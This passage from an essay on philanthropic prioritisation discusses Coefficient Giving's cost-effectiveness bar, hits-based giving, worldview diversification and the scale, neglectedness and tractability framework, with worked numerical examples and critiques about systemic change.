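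Advances in AI were a secondary reason. Coefficient thinks that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid, in which case money saved for later would do less good. Good Ventures had also long wanted to spend faster.

Coefficient calls the $1 billion a one-off surge and admits that the future money may never arrive, because much of it depends on the price of very volatile assets. If that money doesn't arrive, Coefficient will have paid up to $100 per year of healthy life in 2026 and may later have to turn down grants that could provide one for $60 or $70.

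### Grants that will probably fail

Nets and vaccines have a fairly predictable effect, but much of Coefficient's money goes to research and advocacy that may achieve nothing. Karnofsky defended this approach, which he called hits-based giving, in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise prevent none. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and he considered them equally good. By the same reasoning, a grant with a 10% chance of achieving 60 times GiveWell's benchmark just meets a bar of 6 times the benchmark.

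Karnofsky thought the best opportunities would often be risky. Foundations don't need to make a profit or persuade voters, so they can support ideas that companies and governments avoid. If they insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, they will mostly fund ideas that others have already explored. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation, whose agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick, who paid for the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success on that scale could make up for many failures.

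The number of failures is harder to estimate, as Karnofsky acknowledged, because people remember the Green Revolution and forget the projects that failed. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

Coefficient Giving lists some of its results in *Hits-Based Giving*. It funded campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. But its funding for gene drives, a way of altering mosquito populations to stop malaria, hasn't yet saved any lives. One such project, Target Malaria, received more than half the money in the eight grants that had reached 1,000x in the 2019 sample.

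A hits-based funder expects results like this, so it is hard to tell when its estimates are wrong. Suppose it makes 20 grants that each need a 10% chance of success to meet the bar. If the true chance is 10%, all 20 will fail about 12% of the time. If the true chance is only 5%, the grants do half as much expected good as the bar requires, and all 20 will fail about 36% of the time. Twenty failures in a row would suggest that the estimates were too high but would be far from proving it, and they might take decades to observe.

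Coefficient estimates the value of such grants by multiplying several guesses. In one example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Regulators would have to approve the scanner, use it, and then get lead out of the paint. After multiplying the probabilities, Coefficient expected the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%, saving about 23,000 years of healthy life at $15 each, or around 6,500x.

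GiveWell would probably have produced a lower estimate. In 2025 the two organizations compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but were about three times GiveWell's for Coefficient's own grants. The ratio for Coefficient's grants was only 1.27 in 2022, but that comparison involved different researchers and different grants. The lead scanner would still clear the bar if its estimate were divided by three, but a grant that Coefficient puts at 2,000x would not.

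The 1.6 in the conversion is a compromise between these results. GiveWell's estimates were 90% of Coefficient's for one set of grants and 33% for the other, which averages to about 62%, and 1 / 0.62 is about 1.6. The choice matters a lot for the $1 billion. With the compromise, GiveWell's bar of 6 is about 1,330x, well above Coefficient's 1,000x. If Coefficient trusted only its own researchers, GiveWell's bar would be about 920x, and Coefficient would have a slight reason to move money away from GiveWell. If it trusted only GiveWell's researchers, the bar would be about 2,500x, and it should probably move a lot more money to GiveWell.

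Nobody knows which group of researchers is closer to the truth. GiveWell gives these comparisons less weight than Coefficient does, because it thinks estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions." There is some reason to side with the skeptics. Coefficient suspects its models are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and the highest estimates are the most likely to be inflated, as in DCP2.

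### People, animals and the far future

Both bars measure benefits to people in the fairly near future. Longtermists think most of what matters lies much further ahead, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so they prioritize preventing human extinction. Cotra tried to estimate what their last dollar would buy. She looked for a project that, like GiveDirectly, could absorb billions of dollars without becoming much less effective, and settled on speeding up the response to new diseases. The money might pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses and for tools that identify a new virus on the spot. If it brought the necessary technology forward by a year, it would remove part of one year's risk that a pandemic destroys civilization.

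Her estimate was about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk. She meant it to be conservative, because she thought work on risks from AI was more cost-effective. The estimate didn't affect Open Philanthropy's spending at the time, because its longtermist staff were struggling to find enough good grants, whatever the funding bar.

Whether $200 trillion is a good price for saving the world depends on whose welfare counts. If saving the world gives 8 billion people another 40 years each, the price is $625 per year of life, over six times the most that Coefficient will now pay for a healthy year. Counting ten times as many additional years for future generations lowers it to about $57, which is within Coefficient's limit. Longtermists would count vastly more future years. The same problem arises with animals. Campaigns against cages may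 do far more good per dollar than malaria nets if a hen's suffering matters even a little, but they do no good if it doesn't matter.

Coefficient Giving divides its money among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions and compares grants mainly within each set, instead of holding every grant to a single bar. It calls this approach worldview diversification. Coefficient argues in *Worldview Diversification* that there may be no neutral scale for comparing a healthy human year, a hen's year outside a cage and a lower risk of extinction. It accepts that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard.

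It also argues that spreading money makes sense even on a common scale, because each worldview has a limited number of excellent grants. That seems plausible for people and animals. It is much less convincing for the far future, as Cotra pointed out, because a longtermist may think the future matters at least ten billion times as much as the present, and would then rather save the money than spend it on malaria nets.

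Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that when advocates of different worldviews negotiate over a budget, the result depends on things like how stubborn each side is. He thinks a funder would probably do better to work out how much it values each outcome and then maximize the total value. Coefficient would reply that it can't find those values, but fixed budgets can waste money even if nobody can say how many hens are worth one person.

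Suppose that $1,000 averts 10 DALYs in any year, and the same sum spares hens 100 years in cages if spent this year and 1,000 if spent next year. A funder with separate budgets for people and hens could move $1,000 from hens to people this year and $1,000 from people to hens next year. It would avert as many DALYs as before, and hens would spend 900 fewer years in cages.

Cotra has suggested a way to capture some of these gains. She imagines three people with different worldviews who split the money equally before they know much about the world, and who agree to pass some of it to whoever turns out to have surprisingly good opportunities. She would divide perhaps a quarter of the money this way, but not more, because it is unclear what these people should have expected. For instance, factory farms hold a huge number of animals, but she isn't sure whether someone at the start of the Industrial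 Revolution should have expected more or fewer.

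## Scale, neglectedness and tractability

A foundation deciding between malaria and factory farming can't list and rank every possible grant in both fields. Many of the grants don't exist yet, because people rarely design a project until someone might pay for it. Others would fund lobbying or basic research, whose results are very hard to predict. The foundation may also have to pick a field before it can hire the people who would find the grants.

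Effective altruists estimate how much good extra money would do in a cause as a whole using three factors: scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how easily more money or work leads to progress). A particular grant within the cause may do much better or worse than the estimate.

Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, first published on GiveWell's blog in May 2012, argued that most large foundations choose their causes "from the heart." Its guess was that the choice of cause explains most of the variation in how much good foundations do. Another post that month, Karnofsky's (2012) *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, proposed choosing causes by their potential impact and by how much other philanthropists underinvest in them. Of the 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation and one on biological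 threats. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized scale, neglectedness and tractability as criteria in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, and 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, turned them into a formula.

### The formula

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor as a ratio:

- Scale is the good done per 1% of the problem solved.
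- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Multiplying them gives:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra $) = good done / extra $

Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability cancels the middle terms and leaves the marginal value of a dollar. A donor needs this number for each cause to know what she gives up by choosing one over another.

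Suppose a donor has $1 million and two causes to choose from:

| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Good done per 1% solved | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Increase in resources from $1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem solved | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good done | 1,000 units | 100 units |

B is ten times the bigger problem, but the money does ten times as much good in A.

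The example assumes that a 1% increase in resources solves the same percentage of the problem in both causes, even though 1% costs $100,000 in A and $10 million in B. The usual justification is that money has diminishing returns, as when a charity that hands out nets moves on to areas with less malaria. If progress grows with the logarithm of resources, the percentage solved is P = k ln R, where R is the amount spent and k is a constant. The next dollar then solves k/R percent of the problem, so it achieves a tenth as much when a cause already has ten times as much money.

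In the example, k is 10, so each doubling of resources solves 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9%, of the problem. (A 10% increase solves slightly less than 1%, so A's 1,000 units are really about 953.) 80,000 Hours prefers to ask what a doubling would achieve because this is easier to picture than a 1% increase. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might reduce the damage by 10 to 100% for an easy problem and by 1% for a hard one.

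80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* describes logarithmic returns as the most plausible, though returns could diminish faster or a little more slowly. In its example, expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest programs now cost about $3,000 per life. But the $300 figure comes from DCP2, whose cost-effectiveness estimates have tended to be revised downward, so diminishing returns may explain only part of the tenfold rise.

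Research is another common example of diminishing returns, because each new advance takes more work. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But a comment on *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that a doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds far more than before. Returns have therefore diminished only if what matters is the percentage increase rather than the number of transistors added.

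### How far to trust the scores

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two extra points mean ten times as much, then adds the scores. If cause A scores four points more than cause B on neglectedness, two fewer on scale and the same on tractability, it leads by two points, a tenfold advantage. 80,000 Hours would treat that as a close call, as it does any lead of three points or less. It is reasonably confident only when the lead is at least four points, a hundredfold difference. Some of the scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another, which 80,000 Hours doesn't believe.

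The scores also depend on how broadly someone defines a problem. Malaria will look better than global health as a whole, because global health includes many conditions that are more expensive to treat. The difference is real, but it can mislead a donor who compares malaria with all of education.

Scale and neglectedness should also refer to the same problem. Aging causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent it, but most progress on it probably comes from ordinary biomedical research, which is a very large field. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect work out of its neglectedness score, so it lowers the tractability score to avoid overrating the cause. The lower score reflects that doubling a few small institutes would add little to the work already being done elsewhere.

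### Whether neglectedness is needed

John Halstead, then a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks the formula often includes an unnecessary step. If a donor knows what percentage of a problem an extra dollar would solve, she can multiply that percentage by the problem's scale without knowing what anyone else spends. Halstead recommends estimating the effect of extra money directly where possible, and using the three factors only where that isn't possible.

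One of his examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett. A well-tested program for very poor households produced about $1.72 in benefits per dollar. Employing all the world's economists for 50 years cost roughly $300 billion, and China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion. If the economists raised the chance of that change by only 4 percentage points, their work was worth $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar, more than the household program. Pritchett makes this comparison without considering whether economics is neglected.

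The $1.87 is an average over the whole profession, but a donor's money would pay for additional economists beyond the 40,000 or so in Pritchett's calculation. If returns are logarithmic, each would add much less than the average.

The usual reply to Halstead is that the separate factors are easier to estimate than their product. A donor can look up how many people die of malaria and roughly how much the world spends on it. She then has to guess what doubling that spending would achieve, which is difficult but probably easier than guessing what percentage of malaria $1,000 would eliminate. This reply seems right for unfamiliar causes, but there is little reason to go back to the three factors for malaria nets, because GiveWell already has a direct estimate.

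In *Against neglectedness*, Sasha Cooper proposes dropping the neglectedness factor altogether, arguing that a term that cancels out adds nothing and that one could multiply and divide by any arbitrary number in the same way. The factor also involves division by zero when nobody works on a problem, because any contribution is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

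A more serious objection is that returns diminish at different speeds. Creating a good system of global governance would take vastly more work than eliminating one parasitic disease, so its easy opportunities should last longer. People already working in a field may also have missed its best opportunities. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Cooper found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. The total spent on a cause can also include efforts that cancel each other out, such as climate activists' campaigns for and against nuclear power.

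The formula still holds. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) points out that it is just the chain rule from calculus, which applies whether returns rise or fall. If a crowded cause still has plenty of good opportunities, it should get a higher tractability score. It is a mistake to conclude that a cause isn't worth funding just because it is crowded, as people did when they told Cooper that climate change was "not very neglected" and said no more.

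The amount other people spend on a cause may also be evidence of how good it is. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a world where all donors are well informed and want the same things. They would keep moving money until the next dollar did equal good in every cause they funded. If cause B had ten times the scale of cause A and the same tractability, it would end up with ten times the money, and a new donor would gain nothing by choosing A because it was more neglected. Most causes with no funding would be bad ones.

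Real donors know much less than this, and they disagree about what matters. But someone who finds a large, apparently easy problem with hardly any funding should still wonder whether others know something she doesn't. It helps if the neglect has a cause unrelated to the chance of progress, such as most people caring little about chickens. 80,000 Hours suggests that a donor who values something ten times as much as the average person should expect to do about ten times as much good, by her own values, by working on it. Conversely, in the 2012 post on choosing causes, excellent results by other strong funders counted as a sign that there was room for more money.

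### Causes that are too neglected

*A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) gives the examples of fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody works on these problems, which Šimčikas used to see as an advantage. But the first people to try would have to learn everything from scratch, start an organization staffed by beginners, and persuade donors to care about something they had never heard of. A well-known program such as a suicide hotline already has experienced staff and organizations that a donor could fund right away.

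Suppose the first $2 million in a new cause goes on this groundwork and achieves nothing, and the next $3 million does 2,000 units of good per million. A donor with $1 million achieves nothing unless others follow, while a funder with $5 million does 6,000 units of good, compared with about 4,050 in cause A. So the same cause can be too neglected for one donor and a good choice for another. Early work also shows whether the cause is promising, and Šimčikas thinks the value of this information may outweigh the set-up costs.

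Cooper points out that partial progress on some problems is worth almost nothing, since a half-developed vaccine, for example, protects nobody. If everyone knew that a vaccine would take exactly $100 million to develop, every dollar would contribute equally, however much others had already spent, provided that somebody finished the job.

Usually nobody knows the cost in advance, and this uncertainty makes expected returns diminish again. Suppose the cost is as likely to be between $10 million and $20 million as between $20 million and $40 million, or between $40 million and $80 million. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million then adds as much to the chance of success as raising it from $40 million to $80 million, for a quarter of the money. In 2014, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt used this argument to support roughly logarithmic returns to research.

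Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks many causes follow an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid growth, then diminishing returns. His main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. More investment makes panels cheaper and pays for grids and storage that make other panels more useful.

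This may be a good reason for the world to build more solar power, but it is a weaker reason for a donor to fund it. A gift of $1 million would add about 0.0003% to those six months of investment. To compete with cause A, the gift would probably have to fund something the investors ignore, such as changing a regulation that delays their projects.

### Large funders

A funder with a lot of money needs to know what its whole budget will do, as well as what the next dollar will do. Suppose a foundation has $90 million for causes A and B. If it gives everything to A, the total spent there rises from $10 million to $100 million, and the next dollar in A becomes worth no more than the next dollar in B. The $90 million solves about 23% of problem A (10 × ln 10) and does 23,000 units of good. In B it would do about 8,600. A is still better, but by a factor of 2.7, compared with 10 for the first dollar.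 If the foundation then receives more money, it should put $10 into B for every $1 it puts into A.

Returns can also drop suddenly. A charity that already has enough money for its best program will save further donations for later or spend them on something less useful. GiveWell therefore asks how much room for more funding a charity has, meaning how much more money it could use well. Large funders have to ask the same about causes, because months of research into a new field are hard to justify if the field can absorb only $1 million.

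### Systemic change

Some critics think that asking what one more dollar would do leads donors away from politics. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviewing MacAskill's book in 2015, asked what the expected marginal value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would be. She doubted that anyone could put a probability or a value on a completely different society. Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), argued that effective altruists' methods favor programs with easily measured results, such as those researchers can test in randomized trials, over efforts to reform institutions.

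Neglectedness may add to this bias, since successful political movements are usually crowded. *Neglectedness is overrated* gives the example of the campaign to abolish slavery in the British Empire, where Quakers and evangelical Christians worked together and new supporters made the movement harder to ignore. But the example was selected from movements that succeeded, and many others grew large and failed. A commenter replies that joining a popular cause isn't necessarily a waste, but the same time and money could go to a less popular one.

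Donors may also fail to coordinate. Suppose 1,000 donors have $1,000 each. A malaria charity averts 20 DALYs per $1,000, while a campaign for a new law needs the full $1 million and would then avert 50,000. A donor who expects everyone else to give to the malaria charity should do the same, because her $1,000 alone would not be enough to fund the campaign. If they all reason this way, they avert 20,000 DALYs instead of 50,000, although each made the best choice given what the others did.

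The philosopher Brian Berkey replied to the critics in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018). He argues that the basic idea of effective altruism does not rule out political change. If reforming institutions would do the most good, effective altruists should work on that. Critics who believe it would do the most good therefore accept the principle and disagree with effective altruists about the facts. If critics would favor reform even when it helped people less, they have to explain why those people should accept less help.

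Berkey's reply seems right about the principle. It also covers the 1,000 donors, since one of them might do the most good by getting the others to join the campaign. It does less to answer Srinivasan and Gabriel's worry about the method, because donors can accept the principle and still choose malaria every time if they have no idea how to estimate a campaign's chances. Here the $1 million would do more good in the campaign if the campaign's chance of success was above 40%. Donors can find decent evidence on what malaria nets achieve, but they often have little more than a guess about whether a political campaign's chance is 40% or 4%.
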